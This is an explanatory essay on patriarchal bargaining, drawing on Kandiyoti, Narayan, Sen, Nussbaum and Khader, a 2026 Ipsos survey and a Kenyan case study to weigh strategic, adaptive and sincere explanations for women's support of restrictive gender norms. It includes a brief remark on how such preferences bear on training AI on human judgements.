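# Patriarchal bargaining: women's support for restrictive gender norms read as strategy, and what an AI should make of it

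## Why women's support for restrictive norms needs explaining

Patriarchal bargaining, an idea from sociology and gender studies, describes women who go along with rules that favour men, and often defend those rules, because they get security or standing in return. The sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti named this arrangement the "patriarchal bargain" in 1988. The rules are restrictive gender norms, which limit what women may do, wear, own or decide more than they limit men. Examples include wifely obedience and the seclusion of women in the home. Many women endorse such norms, meaning they say or believe the norms are right, and scholars disagree about why.

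For *International Women's Day 2026* (2026), a survey carried out with King's College London, Ipsos questioned 23,268 adults in 29 countries between 24 December 2025 and 9 January 2026. On average across the countries, 20% agreed that a wife should always obey her husband and 57% disagreed, while 17% agreed that a woman should not appear too independent or self-sufficient. King's College London's headline, *Almost a third of Gen Z men agree a wife should obey her husband* (2026), is about young men, but women's answers also vary by generation.

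| Share who agree (29-country average) | Gen Z (born 1996–2012) | Millennials (1980–1995) | Gen X (1966–1979) | Baby Boomers (1945–1965) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wife should always obey her husband: women | 18% | 19% | 13% | 6% |
| The same: men | 31% | 29% | 21% | 13% |
| A woman should not appear too independent or self-sufficient: women | 15% | 17% | 13% | 9% |
| The same: men | 24% | 22% | 16% | 12% |
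| It causes problems in a marriage if a woman earns more than her husband: women | 25% | 30% | 31% | 27% |
| The same: men | 29% | 27% | 23% | 18% |

Women are less likely than men of their generation to agree with the first two statements. Still, nearly one in five of the younger women agree that a wife should always obey her husband, three times the share among Baby Boomers. We cannot tell from a single round of interviews whether that gap is due to generation or stage of life, since some women may drop the view as they age.

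The statement about earnings is an exception to the pattern. Among Baby Boomers, Gen X and Millennials, women agree with it more than men do. Unlike the other two, it is a prediction about marriages rather than a claim about how they should be, so a woman can agree with it because she has seen it happen, even if she thinks it deplorable. Some of the older women may be describing the problems a high wage causes for a wife.

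Agreement on obedience varies much more between countries than between generations, from 66% in Indonesia, 60% in Malaysia and 52% in India to 4% in Sweden. These totals combine men and women, so they do not measure women's support. Ipsos also cautions that its samples in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa and several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and its Indian sample is urban. Poor rural women, who often have the fewest alternatives to marriage, hardly appear in the data.

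### The puzzle

People often support rules that restrict them. A driver may favour speed limits because everyone else has to slow down too. A restrictive gender norm demands obedience of wives but not of husbands, so this usual reason for accepting a restriction is missing.

The norm may benefit some women in some respects. Obedience may come with a husband's duty to provide, and a veil may have a religious meaning that the woman wearing it values. When Ipsos asked who gains from traditional roles, 20% of women said that women benefit most when men keep to traditional masculine roles, 29% said that women benefit most when men do not, and 32% saw no effect either way. We need to explain why a woman would call a rule right when it gives her less say than her husband, and how much her saying so reveals about what she wants.

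### Complying, professing, believing, enforcing

"Support" can refer to four different things, and a survey answer tends to blur them.

A woman's compliance with a norm is, on its own, weak evidence that she approves of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009) describes the philosopher Uma Narayan's work on the women of a Sufi Pirzada community. These women veil although they find the burqa uncomfortable and a cause of injuries, and they worry that stopping would hurt their reputation with family and neighbours.

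A woman professes the norm when she tells someone, such as a pollster or her mother-in-law, that it is right. Ipsos measured only this one of the four, and what people profess can depend on who is listening. In India, Ipsos interviewed about 1,800 of its roughly 2,200 respondents face to face; elsewhere, people answered online.

A woman believes a norm if she privately thinks it is right, and enforces it if she applies it to others, as when a grandmother scolds a girl for going out alone. The grandmother may do this without believing the norm at all, if neighbours would shun the whole family for the girl's behaviour.

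People's expectations about others help to distinguish the four. Ipsos asked respondents whether more people in their country would agree or disagree with each statement. A quarter expected more people to agree than disagree that a wife should always obey her husband, although clearly more people disagreed in most of the countries. On whether a husband should have the final word on important decisions at home, 31% expected more agreement than disagreement, while 21% agreed themselves. Heejung Chung, who directs the institute at King's College London that worked on the survey, concludes that many people feel pressure from expectations that most of their compatriots do not share. If she is right, some women who do not hold the norm profess it to satisfy other people who do not hold it either.

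The inference is weaker in some countries than in others. In Türkiye, 41% of respondents expected more people to agree than disagree with the statement on obedience, while only 29% agreed with it themselves. But the Turkish sample is better off and more urban than the country as a whole, so respondents may be right about what their less connected compatriots believe.

### Four explanations

Suppose a woman has said that wives should obey, and means it at least in part. Four explanations compete.

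- Internalised belief: she acquired the belief through upbringing or pressure, and would keep it if her options changed. A widow with her own house and income still asks her brother-in-law's permission to travel, because she grew up thinking that a decent woman asks.
- Adaptive preference: deprivation or oppression has shaped what she wants, and her wanting it seems to help keep her deprived or oppressed. A girl whom no school would admit comes to find study unappealing, and stays at home when a school opens.
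- Strategic bargain: she supports the norm because, with the alternatives she has, support gets her more than refusal would. A wife with no earnings praises obedience in front of the in-laws who house her, and would stop if she had a wage.
- Considered conviction: she has weighed the norm against criticism and can defend it. A woman defers to her husband because she reads the Bible as requiring it, and she answers objections with reasons of her own.

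The last example is a character devised by the philosopher Andrea Westlund, who compared her with an older one, Thomas Hill's "Deferential Wife". Hill's wife wears the clothes her husband prefers and moves where he wants to live. She thinks women are at least men's equals in mind and body, but that their proper role is to serve, and she is glad and proud to do it. The two women could look identical from outside, but Westlund distinguishes them by how they respond when someone challenges them. The religious woman takes up the question and gives her reasons, which need not persuade anyone else. The Deferential Wife, as Westlund reads her, has no good reason to offer for ranking her husband's preferences above her own.

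An adaptive preference and a strategic bargain are also hard to tell apart because both respond to a lack of options. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a woman who puts up with a badly paid job and poor conditions as her lot in life. Nussbaum thinks Jayamma has no conception of herself as someone with rights that others can violate. Harriet Baber, another philosopher, replies that Jayamma has ordinary wants but poor prospects, so she has settled for second best and would take a raise if anyone offered one. The two accounts predict different behaviour when a better offer arrives, but many women never get one, and for them observers have to judge from less direct evidence.

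More than one explanation can apply to the same woman. Narayan holds that patriarchy has distorted some, but not all, of the desires of the veiling women she discusses, and that both kinds of desire influence how they bargain.

The philosopher Ann Cudd uses an older term, "false consciousness", for false beliefs that people form under oppression and that help to sustain it, such as the belief that a woman's place is in the home. The term is narrower than "internalised belief", since a belief can come from upbringing without being false. A woman who is bargaining may have no false belief.

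### The fox and the grapes

The term "adaptive preference" comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, who discussed the problem in an essay, *Utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), and then in a book, *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983). He starts with the fable of the fox who cannot reach a bunch of grapes and decides that they are sour. In La Fontaine's version, which Elster quotes at the start of the chapter, the fox is nearly starving and would gladly have eaten them. La Fontaine ends by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining.

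Elster is criticizing utilitarianism, the theory that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. A utilitarian who consults the fox's preferences will find no loss of welfare in keeping him away from the grapes for good, since he does not want sour grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he cannot have them, so his preference can hardly justify excluding him. Elster calls this process adaptive preference formation, and in his account it happens without people's control or awareness. The fox therefore differs from a bargainer, who knows that the grapes are sweet.

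The fable does not require oppression, only grapes that are out of reach. In his Cambridge lectures, *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) considered deprivation. He imagined a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content. Sen thought it absurd to conclude from this contentment that the person has a high standard of living. He denied that happiness could be the only thing that counts, but not that it has value.

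Two years later, in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) applied the argument to women. He reported that observers had often remarked that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or would answer by describing how her family was doing. Some authors inferred that personal welfare is not a usable notion in such societies, but Sen disagreed. Such perceptions vary within a society, and he thought that politics or paid work outside the home can change them sharply. Hunger and illness also harm a woman whether or not she thinks she has separate interests. And where families divide food and medical care unequally, a wife's habit of thinking only of the family helps the inequality last. He wrote that unequal orders often survive "by making allies out of the deprived".

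Sen also saw the sense in this adaptation. Someone who limits her desires to what seems feasible spares herself much disappointment, which is roughly La Fontaine's point in the fable of the fox and the grapes. But anyone who measures her welfare by her satisfaction will miss most of what she lacks.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences, including some that women have about their own lives, are a bad basis for social policy. She concedes that this invites a charge of paternalism, and replies in part that governments should secure women's capability to do certain central things and let women choose whether to do them.

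The philosopher Donald Bruckner objects to treating adaptation as a defect in itself. He gives the example of a tennis player who trains for years, sees that she will never reach the Olympics and comes to prefer being a local star. She may not have noticed the change, but it serves her well, and Bruckner thinks her preference is rational as long as she endorses it on reflection. His objection works against any view that a preference is suspect merely because it adapts to the available options, since nearly everyone's preferences do that to some degree. It has little force against Sen's case, because the tennis player is neither ill nor exploited.

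Later definitions therefore add a condition about harm. The philosopher Serene Khader calls a preference adaptive when it is inconsistent with basic flourishing (adequate nutrition, for example), it formed under conditions that do not favour flourishing, and the person might be persuaded to change it after scrutiny and under better conditions. Khader adds that behaviour alone cannot show that a preference is adaptive, since a woman may just be choosing the best available option. A woman's agreement that wives should obey is not enough to meet Khader's conditions; we would also need to know whether obedience harms her and what she might come to want under better conditions.

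### Stated preferences as a guide

Which explanation is right matters to anyone who uses what people say they want as a guide to what is good for them. When an aid agency asks women whether they want paid work, one may say no because she fears her husband's reaction, and another because she has thought it over and prefers to be at home. A safe job offer might change only the first woman's answer. Developers of AI systems face the same difficulty when they train models on human judgements, for instance by asking people which of two answers is better. If a woman picks the answer that advises a wife to defer to her husband, any of the four explanations could account for her choice. A model trained to treat that choice as her settled value, when she was bargaining, may repeat the advice to women who have wages and somewhere else to live. But if she was expressing a conviction, a developer who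 discards her judgement as the product of oppression overrules a view she could have defended.

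## Identifying the terms of a patriarchal bargain

To find out whether a woman is bargaining, we need to know what she gives up, what she gets in return and what else she could do. In *Bargaining with Patriarchy*, Kandiyoti (1988) examined these questions in two broad types of society. She thought feminist writers used "patriarchy" too abstractly, often for any kind of male dominance, and so overlooked how arrangements between men and women differ from place to place. She proposed studying those arrangements through the ways women cope with them. If wives in one region refuse to work in their husbands' fields, and wives in another defend their own seclusion, they are probably living under different rules.

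Kandiyoti calls those rules a patriarchal bargain. Men and women both go along with them, though either may contest or renegotiate them. The rules can vary by class, caste and ethnicity within one society. Her two types are simplified, and real societies lie on a continuum between them. At one end, a mother and her children manage their affairs with some independence from the husband. At the other, the whole household is a single unit under a male head. She drew her cases from other researchers' studies and called the result a mere sketch, so the article interprets their findings but does not test that interpretation.

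### Wives who charge for their labour

Kandiyoti had taught and done research in Turkey from 1969 to 1980, and the literature on farming projects in sub-Saharan Africa came as a culture shock to her. The projects' planners gave land, credit and supplies to men. They assumed that a husband, as head of the household, could call on his wife's unpaid labour, but wives often refused to provide it.

In the Mwea irrigated rice settlement in Kenya, women had no plots of their own and no control over what their husbands earned. Life there became so intolerable that wives commonly left their husbands.

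Women in the Gambia had more to bargain with because they had other work they could do. They had long grown rice in tidal swamps, and husbands and wives each raised their own crops and controlled what they produced. When a new scheme gave irrigated land and credit only to men, custom still limited the work a husband could demand, so he had to pay his wife a wage or lend her an irrigated plot for any extra work. In the rainy season she could grow her own swamp rice instead, and the men had to wait for days when their wives were not working in their own fields.

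Kandiyoti attributes this resistance to how little husbands in such societies provide. Many marriages are polygynous (a man may have several wives), and a wife usually has to support herself and her children, including paying for their schooling, with varying amounts of help. If she gave up her fields, she would depend on a man who might not support her. Yoruba women in Nigeria, for instance, negotiate over the farm work they do for their husbands while building up a trade that will eventually let them stop.

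Wives may accept more dependence when their husbands offer more in return. The historian Kristin Mann suggests that Yoruba women in colonial Lagos were enthusiastic about Christian marriage, although it made them more dependent, because they expected it to protect them better. In Zambia, men resisted the more modern "ordinance" marriage and preferred customary marriage, which gave them fewer obligations to their wives and children. People in both places seem to have understood that there was a trade-off between a wife's autonomy and her husband's responsibility.

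The farming cases record what women did after outsiders had changed the terms, often abruptly, but we learn little from them about what the same women had thought of their marriages before. Kandiyoti also warns that marriage, residence and inheritance rules vary widely within Africa, so her "sub-Saharan" type does not describe every family there.

### Bride, mother, mother-in-law

Classic patriarchy is Kandiyoti's name for the system at the other end of the continuum. She finds the clearest examples in North Africa, the Muslim Middle East, India and China, among Hindus, Confucians and Muslims. In the typical household, three generations live together and the senior man has authority over everyone else, including the younger men. High mortality and other constraints kept many families from living this way, but it remained a powerful ideal. She leaves out Greece, where people also highly value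 women's sexual purity, because Greek women inherit and control property.

Under classic patriarchy, a girl's family marries her very young into a household headed by her husband's father. She ranks below all the men and below the older women, especially her mother-in-law. Her dowry, if she has one, goes directly to the groom's family and does not include productive property such as land. She normally cannot claim a share of her father's estate either. In Muslim communities she has a right to inherit, but if she claimed her share she would lose the favour of her brothers, the only people she can turn to if her husband divorces or mistreats her. She therefore has to choose between property and her brothers' protection.

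How isolated a bride is depends on local custom. Arabs married within the kin group more often than Turks did, and a woman's own family kept an interest in her honour and a say in protecting it after she married. Among Turks, responsibility for her honour fell mainly on her husband. A Turkish bride therefore had less help to call on, and her position was closer to that of the "stranger-bride" of prerevolutionary China.

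The bride can secure a place in her husband's family only by bearing sons. The family counts her children as part of its line and takes her work without acknowledging it. But a married son normally stays in the household, and through him she can get support in old age and the labour of a daughter-in-law, which is the only labour she will ever control.

When a woman's sons marry, she gains authority over their wives. This gives her a reason to discourage romantic love between each young couple, since a son who is devoted to his wife may listen less to his mother. The young wife has the opposite interest and tries to evade her mother-in-law's control. Kandiyoti finds this struggle across the whole region, with local variations. As a result, another woman often enforces the rules on a young woman from day to day.

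Kandiyoti cites the anthropologist Margery Wolf, who described the "uterine family" in China, made up of a woman and her own children, bound by affection inside the husband's family. A mother who kept her sons' loyalty could end up with more power than the ageing patriarch. That power was hers alone and did not make her daughters-in-law any freer.

The reward came decades after the hardship, and only if a woman lived long enough, bore sons and kept their loyalty. Many women never received it. Some were divorced for infertility; others had no surviving sons, or sons who neglected them. As Kandiyoti points out, people put such cases down to bad luck while the system seemed to work for everyone else, so a bride could see a destitute widow next door and still expect to do well herself.

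The delay before a wife gains authority over daughters-in-law helps to explain why women of different ages might support the same norm. A bride who rejects her mother-in-law's authority rejects a position she hopes to hold later. A woman of fifty has already submitted to a mother-in-law to reach that position, and would lose by any reform that freed her daughters-in-law. In China, women resisted the Marriage Law of 1950 even though it was meant to benefit them. Wolf studied their reluctance but concluded that Chinese women would no longer be content with the limited security they could get by managing family relationships.

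### Why women keep up seclusion at a loss

Under classic patriarchy, a woman's withdrawal from work outside the home is a sign of status among wealthier families. It can take the form of veiling or purdah, the practice of keeping women apart from unrelated men. Poorer families may follow the same rules even though they need the money women could earn. Kandiyoti argues that women resist breaking these rules, even when following them causes hardship, because the family's standing depends on following them.

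Her example is the lacemakers of Narsapur, India, whom the sociologist Maria Mies studied. They belong to the Kapu, a caste of former warriors whose women once lived in seclusion. When Mies studied them, they were making lace at home for the world market. Mies argued that the whole business depended on the belief that these women could not work outside the house. The belief made them easier to exploit, because a worker who will not leave home has little chance of finding a better employer.

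Working at home could serve a lacemaker's interests even if a job outside paid more, because her respectability is the basis of her claim to support from her husband and sons. Taking such a job might weaken that claim, and the wage might be too low or too uncertain to live on without them. A single family also cannot change what the neighbours regard as respectable, so the first household to send its women out to work would lose standing while the rest waited to see what happened.

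Seclusion has nearly the opposite effect for Hausa women in West Africa, a case Kandiyoti mentions. Islamic seclusion reduces the work their husbands can demand of them, and they use the time to trade, mainly selling cooked food. Seclusion therefore protects a Hausa trader's time and some income of her own, though from the outside she and a Narsapur lacemaker may both seem to be submitting to the same norm. Someone who knew only that a woman supported seclusion could not tell which situation she was in.

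The strategic reading of the lacemakers is plausible, but a woman who sincerely thinks outside work is shameful would also stay at home and accept the same low price for her lace. Her response to a better offer that left her standing intact would help to show whether she is acting from strategy or belief. A better offer would also help in the case of Jayamma, the underpaid worker Nussbaum and Baber disagree about.

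### When the bargain breaks down

Men under classic patriarchy could offer women economic protection because they jointly owned property, such as land, animals or a business. Market forces and deepening poverty have since deprived many families of that property. When every member of a household has to earn money to survive, Kandiyoti writes, men's economic protection of women becomes a myth.

She takes a village in Bangladesh as an example. Mead Cain and colleagues found that almost a third of the widows there headed their own households and were trying to live on wages. Few jobs were open to them, and those paid little and irregularly. In the researchers' account, men's authority rested on material resources, while only custom obliged men to look after women. Poverty weakened that obligation, but the restrictions that kept women out of better work remained. The risk of losing men's support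 gave women a strong reason to have many children, though children in a poor family would probably be unable to support their mothers.

A son who no longer expects land from his father can leave home earlier. His wife escapes her mother-in-law and runs her own household much sooner, but she can no longer look forward to having daughters-in-law under her. For women already in middle age, the change may be a personal tragedy, because they obeyed as brides and the younger women they expected to obey them have moved out.

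Kandiyoti supports this with Wolf's statistics on suicide among Chinese women. Suicide rates had once been highest among young women, especially new brides, but from the 1930s they rose sharply among women over 45. Wolf linked the change to sons' new freedom to choose their own wives, which took away older women's power and respect as mothers-in-law. We would expect this shift if the burden had moved from brides to mothers-in-law, but the evidence is indirect, since suicide rates have many causes and the figures do not record what the women themselves thought they had lost.

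Some women respond to the breakdown by demanding that men honour the old terms. The sociologist Maxine Molyneux, whom Kandiyoti quotes, accepted that false consciousness can play a part in women's resistance to change. But she added that piecemeal reform can threaten some women's practical interests in the short term, or remove a form of protection without replacing it. For example, a wife with no wage may lose more from a law that weakens her husband's duty to support her than she gains from one that ends her duty to obey him.

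Kandiyoti summarises the exchange as submissiveness and propriety in return for protection, so a woman who claims that protection has to keep her side. Kandiyoti uses this to explain why some women who go out to work become stricter about modesty. Often they have not chosen to work and feel exposed outside the home. By veiling, they signal that they are still respectable and so still deserve protection. On this account, the economic pressure that pushes a woman into factory work can also lead her to veil, even though her mother may not have done so.

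Kandiyoti reads Iranian women's support for Ayatollah Khomeini in the same way. Khomeini, who led Iran after the 1979 revolution, urged women to stay at home, and many of them supported him enthusiastically. She thinks they heard an implicit promise that men would take more responsibility for them, at a time when women had very few other options. She cites Farah Azari, a writer on Iranian women, who suggested that younger women took up the veil because its restrictions seemed a small sacrifice for security, stability and respect.

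That may well describe some of Khomeini's supporters. Others could have supported him out of religious conviction or hostility to the Shah, and Kandiyoti gives no figures that would separate the two groups. If her explanation is right, women who depended on men's earnings, or expected to, should have been more in favor of keeping women at home than equally devout women who could support themselves.

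Kandiyoti finds a parallel in the United States, where the household of classic patriarchy was not the norm. The bargain there was that the husband earned the family's income and the wife kept the home. The writer Barbara Ehrenreich traced men's retreat from the breadwinner role to the 1950s, and concluded that men had already loosened their obligations by the time feminists began to demand more autonomy for women. Feminists responded by seeking equal pay and opportunities so that they would not need a breadwinner, while antifeminists tried to tie men more closely to the family. Kandiyoti suggests that the antifeminists were trying to restore an older bargain, and that feminists were a convenient group to blame for its collapse.

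Similarly, the anthropologist Faye Ginsburg argued that many American women who campaigned against abortion feared that once sex no longer implied parenthood, men would feel less pressure to take responsibility for a pregnancy. Kandiyoti considers that concern well founded, since women raising children had few other reliable sources of emotional and material support. She calls for examining such women sympathetically instead of quickly labeling them.

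Women may support a bargain's norms while it works because they benefit from them, and after it breaks down because they want to recover those benefits. If a scholar counts both as strategy, no amount of support for a norm could ever count against the strategic reading. Kandiyoti says that conservatism is one of several responses open to women, and the American feminists chose another under much the same pressures. To be useful, the theory has to predict which women will respond in which way. The obvious candidate for a predictor is a woman's exit option, meaning what she could live on, and how, if she left or refused. If so, women with a secure income of their own should be less eager than others to restore the old terms.

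### Unequal parties, and habits learned early

Kandiyoti uses "bargain" for an unequal exchange in which women, as a rule, have the weaker position. Before publication, two colleagues pointed out to her that the word usually means a deal between more or less equal parties. She agreed that it was imperfect but kept it because the alternatives she considered, "contract", "deal" and "scenario", did not convey that the rules are fluid and that people struggle over them.

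Getting something in return does not show that a woman agreed to the terms or that they are just. A girl who marries at fourteen into her father-in-law's house enters an arrangement that others made before she was born, though she may still make good use of whatever choices it leaves her.

Kandiyoti makes her other, more easily missed qualification in her conclusion, where she writes that patriarchal bargains influence both women's rational choices and the more unconscious side of their sense of themselves as women. Girls grow up among people who live by these rules, and go on living among them as adults. Earlier in the article, she argues that the prospect of eventually gaining a senior woman's authority encourages "a thorough internalization" of the system. She therefore treats strategy and internalised belief as compatible, and people who cite her as showing that women merely pretend to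 accept restrictive norms have misread her.

A woman asked whether she supports a norm as a bargain or out of conviction might truthfully answer "both". Suppose obedience is a young wife's best hope of security, and her mother, who wants her to be safe, has taught her from childhood that a good wife obeys. The daughter grows up believing it, and the belief serves her interests as long as her options stay the same.

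### Kandiyoti's second thoughts

Kandiyoti soon limited how far the breakdown of a patriarchal bargain could explain politics. In MERIP's *Women, Islam and the State* (1991), she repeated that social and economic change had damaged the foundations of patriarchy and so made conservative ideologies more attractive as compensation. She thought this might explain part of the popular appeal of Islamist movements, but not why some states wrote such ideas into policy and others did not. Explaining why a woman supports a veiling law therefore does not explain why a government passed it.

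In 1998 Kandiyoti re-examined the whole argument in the essay *Gender, Power and Contestation: Rethinking "Bargaining with Patriarchy"*. By then scholars were studying women with theories of power and resistance developed mainly for peasants and workers, and she questioned how well those theories fit relations between men and women. Her own account of the life cycle suggests one reason for doubt. A bride can expect to become a mother-in-law as she ages, unlike a tenant farmer, who does not expect to become a landlord by growing old. The bride also lives with the people who have power over her, and may love some of them. This makes it harder to describe her as a member of one group quietly resisting another.

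Later researchers have worried about a crude version of the idea. *Women bargaining with patriarchy in coastal Kenya* (2019), an ethnographic study of a fishing village, cites the development scholar Cecile Jackson, who observed that people often take Kandiyoti's phrase to mean a simple barter of power for material security. The study adds two objections. First, the rules should not be treated as fixed, because women sometimes change them while appearing to follow them. Second, women bargain with many people besides husbands, on terms that shift as they marry, divorce or grow old. The second objection applies more to later work that looks only at married couples than to Kandiyoti's own article, in which mothers-in-law, brothers and sons are important.

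Women may also want to revise a bargain without abandoning it. In *Afghan values or women's rights?* (2011), a study of women in urban Afghanistan, Kabeer, Khan and Adlparvar concluded that the women might not believe in individual rights but wanted rights and responsibilities shared more fairly between the sexes. A woman with that view could tell a pollster that a wife should obey and still think her husband owes her more than he gives.

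Kandiyoti has since come to doubt that patriarchy still works as it did. At a book launch in November 2019, described in Shenoy's *Gender, Governance and Islam*, she argued that people no longer take patriarchy for granted and that those who want to preserve it must rely more on propaganda and force. She calls their effort "masculinist restoration". In her view, rising violence against women is a sign that patriarchy is failing. She also told Shenoy that both men and women are on each side of these conflicts. In an interview for Feminist Yaklaşımlar's *On Sexism and the Crisis of Democracy Today* (2023), she said that "patriarchy" was no longer an accurate name for resistance to gender equality.

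If she is right, we should be careful about applying the 1988 article to current events. A woman who veils because the police will arrest her otherwise gets nothing in return except safety from the police. Calling that a trade of propriety for protection would stretch the word "bargain", though her behaviour may be just as prudent.

### Questions to ask of any case

Six questions cover most of what we need to know about a particular bargain. The answers describe the exchange available to a woman, but they do not prove that she supports a norm because of that exchange, since she might support the norm without it.

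We can try them out on Najima, a 30-year-old woman in the Kenyan study. She belongs to the Mijikenda, an ethnic group of the Kenyan coast. Her father died when she was about seven. At about ten she went to Mombasa as a domestic servant, and she ran away after the man of the house sexually abused her. She later married a palm-wine tapper, and remembered her first day in his homestead as the day her life became secure. They have four children, and she sells fried fish. One day in February 2012, she was frying fish in a leaking pan while a baby cried, and her husband called her to cook lunch for his friends. She looked pleased, agreed loudly and left the fish.

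- What does she give up? Najima gives up time that she could have spent on her trade and her baby. She also does without her husband's help: asking him to hold the child in front of his colleagues might have embarrassed him and damaged her reputation.

- What does she receive? She has a house, a farm and the standing of a wife and mother. Her good name also helps her to keep using the nearest borehole and collecting palm leaves and husks for firewood. The profits from the fish are small, but she controls them.

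- From whom does she receive it? Some of it comes from people other than her husband. His contacts among the fishermen let her buy fish on credit, and she needs the goodwill of the men who own the palm trees. A researcher who asked only what her husband gives her would underestimate what she gains by being a good wife.

- When does she receive it? Najima gets much of her return now, whereas a bride under classic patriarchy may wait thirty years for hers. A long wait makes the bargain riskier, because sons can die or move away, and the rules can change before she benefits. But Najima has something to wait for as well, since her husband's friends think that more sons would raise his standing, and sons may strengthen her position too.

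- Who enforces the rule? Her husband's friends and colleagues drink under a tree in front of the house, where they can watch what she does, and they talk about their wives. One of them called her an ideal wife. That makes it hard to interpret her cheerful answer about the lunch. She may have been glad to do it, or she may have been performing for an audience whose opinion affects her access to firewood and fish.

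- What would refusal cost her? A single refusal might cost Najima some embarrassment, and a reputation for refusing could cost her access to the things she needs for her trade. Leaving the marriage would be worse. The villagers regard divorced women from distant places as very poor, because they have too few relatives nearby to help them when food runs short. Najima has no father to return to, and her mother had already left for Mombasa when Najima ran away from her job. The study does not report what her husband would do if she said no, so we cannot say how much of the cost she would actually have to pay. Her own estimate matters too: if she expects a refusal to end the marriage, she has reason to obey, even if her husband would have forgiven her by the evening.

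## Deceived, convinced or bargaining: the rival descriptions

When Najima's husband called her away from the fish she was frying, she looked pleased and agreed loudly. A visitor might conclude that she had no choice, that she thinks wives should come when called, or that she was protecting the reputation her trade depends on. Uma Narayan (2002) argues in *Minds of Their Own* that outsiders tend to assume coercion or brainwashing, and that these assumptions usually misdescribe women.

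### Prisoners and dupes

Narayan calls these two mistakes the "prisoner of patriarchy" and the "dupe of patriarchy". Other people impose every restriction on the prisoner against her will, so she complies without endorsing any of them. The dupe accepts her culture's norms so completely that nobody needs to force her. Narayan thinks both figures come from an "imperialism of the imagination". People who picture either figure don't expect veiled women to disagree with one another about veiling. Those who picture a prisoner assume that a veiled woman feels just what they would feel under a veil, and those who picture a dupe assume that her mind is wholly unlike theirs.

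Some women are coerced into following restrictive norms. In Newslaundry's *The burqa paradox* (2024), a writer recalls a mother who wore the burqa because her husband insisted. The embarrassed child begged both parents to let her go without it, at least on the way to school, but the father refused. A child's memory is fair evidence of who made the decision, but weaker evidence of what the mother thought of the burqa.

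A woman under heavy pressure may also see that pressure clearly. A contributor to the Deccan Herald objects to the assumption that women like her are too used to subjugation to feel outrage. She writes that the burqa was not particularly comfortable, but that it was the least of her concerns in a country of institutionalised misogyny, and that outrage would have been futile.

Narayan's main example is the veiled women of the Sufi Pirzada community, whose complaints suggest that they are not dupes. Many say that the burqa makes them giddy and faint in hot weather, and that they trip into drains because they cannot see properly. Many also joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. More seriously, they recognise that purdah has limited their schooling, made it harder to shop or visit relatives, and kept them ignorant of much that happens nearby, and they call themselves "frogs in a well".

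Even so, they have reasons to continue. For many, the burqa is part of who they are, and they would feel worse without it in company than they do wearing it in the heat. Others mention that it lets a woman in a hurry go out without changing her old housework clothes. She can also tell her husband that she is going to the bazaar and go to the cinema with a friend instead, and he won't recognise her if they pass in the street. The women care about their reputation and their elders' approval for emotional as well as practical reasons.

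Narayan describes such a woman as choosing a "bundle of elements". She wants some of these elements, such as her family's respect, and dislikes others, such as the heat, but she has no power to keep only the ones she likes. Narayan borrows Kandiyoti's phrase and calls this bargaining with patriarchy. Some women have much more room to negotiate than others, and the penalties for refusing can be severe. Narayan insists that these women are still choosing, and asks feminists to recognize both the constraint and the choice.

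She takes the same view of arranged marriage. Many women she knew in India faced strong pressure to accept one, and some eventually gave in. She thinks some of those women knew quite well what they were agreeing to, and why. She adds that people may be more realistic about their situation when oppression is blatant than when it is subtle. If so, a woman in a burqa may understand her position better than a woman who is sure she wears makeup only to please herself.

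The Pirzada women's complaints show that they are not dupes in Narayan's sense, since a dupe endorses every aspect of the practice. But the complaints are compatible with a milder kind of internalised belief. People grumble about duties they never question. A man may hate getting up for dawn prayers and still be certain that God requires them. A Pirzada woman could likewise curse the heat and still be sure that decent women cover themselves, because she grew up believing it. Women who feel that the burqa is part of who they are may be more like her than like the women who wear it to the cinema. Narayan reports what "many" of the women say and what "others" say, which shows how varied their attitudes are but not which is most common.

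Most of this evidence concerns compliance, not endorsement. It is enough to support Narayan's political conclusion that states should not force women to unveil, because that conclusion depends on whether women are choosing. To explain why a woman endorses the rule, we would also need to know whether she would still endorse it if she would lose nothing by giving up the burqa.

### Adaptive preferences and women's agency

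Philosophers who write about adaptive preferences face a complaint much like Narayan's. Some theorists of justice would ignore what people say they want when those people seem to prefer mistreatment. Begon notes in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) that critics worry this calls those people's rationality into question. Serene Khader took up the complaint in a 2012 paper that asks whether theories of adaptive preference have to deny women's agency. She answers that some theories do deny it, but that a theory can avoid this if it doesn't define adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy.

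Autonomy here means governing one's life by one's own judgement. Khader explains in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* that we defer to people's decisions about their own lives partly because we regard the decisions as theirs, as when a doctor accepts a patient's view about treatment. Saying that a woman's choice is not autonomous removes the usual reason for deferring to her. A theory on which oppression itself makes people less autonomous therefore invites outsiders to overrule the oppressed more readily than they would overrule others.

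Khader has two families of theory in mind. "Substantive" theorists hold that a person is autonomous only if her values have a certain content. Natalie Stoljar, for example, argues that a woman does not act autonomously when she acts on an oppressive norm she has internalised, such as that having children matters more for women than education. "Social" theorists hold that autonomy consists partly in having certain living conditions. For them, a woman with no path to economic security except marriage may lack autonomy no matter how carefully she thinks.

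The charge has less force against "procedural" theorists, who disregard the content of a desire and ask how the person came to identify with it. Martin (2024) explains in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy* that, on this view, a woman can choose subordination autonomously if she has reflected on it critically and still identifies with it. Martin objects that procedural theorists notice threats to autonomy such as punishment or another person's control more easily than a culture's influence on what its members find desirable.

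Khader considers a teenage girl who accepts the match her parents propose because girls who finish school cannot find decent jobs, while marriage offers some security. The girl may dream of a career but see that she cannot, alone and soon, change the world so that finishing school leads to one. If we declare that she is not autonomous, we lose a reason to ask why she is leaving school, which might be because of violence in the classroom. If we think autonomy means having good opportunities, we can tell ourselves that blocking the marriage makes her freer, though it takes away the option she chose. We may also forget that a bad option can be valuable to someone whose other options are worse. Khader thinks it may make sense to remove early marriage only when it is replaced by something the girl herself recognises as realistic.

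Such a girl may have absorbed the norm as well as adapted to it. She may be right that marriage is her best route to economic security in wartime, and also believe that it is wrong for women to earn an income. Khader agrees that something is wrong with that belief, but doubts that the problem is a lack of autonomy. Boys in the same town have absorbed the belief that they should earn an income because they are boys. Their upbringing shaped them just as much, so if socialisation destroys autonomy, they lack it too.

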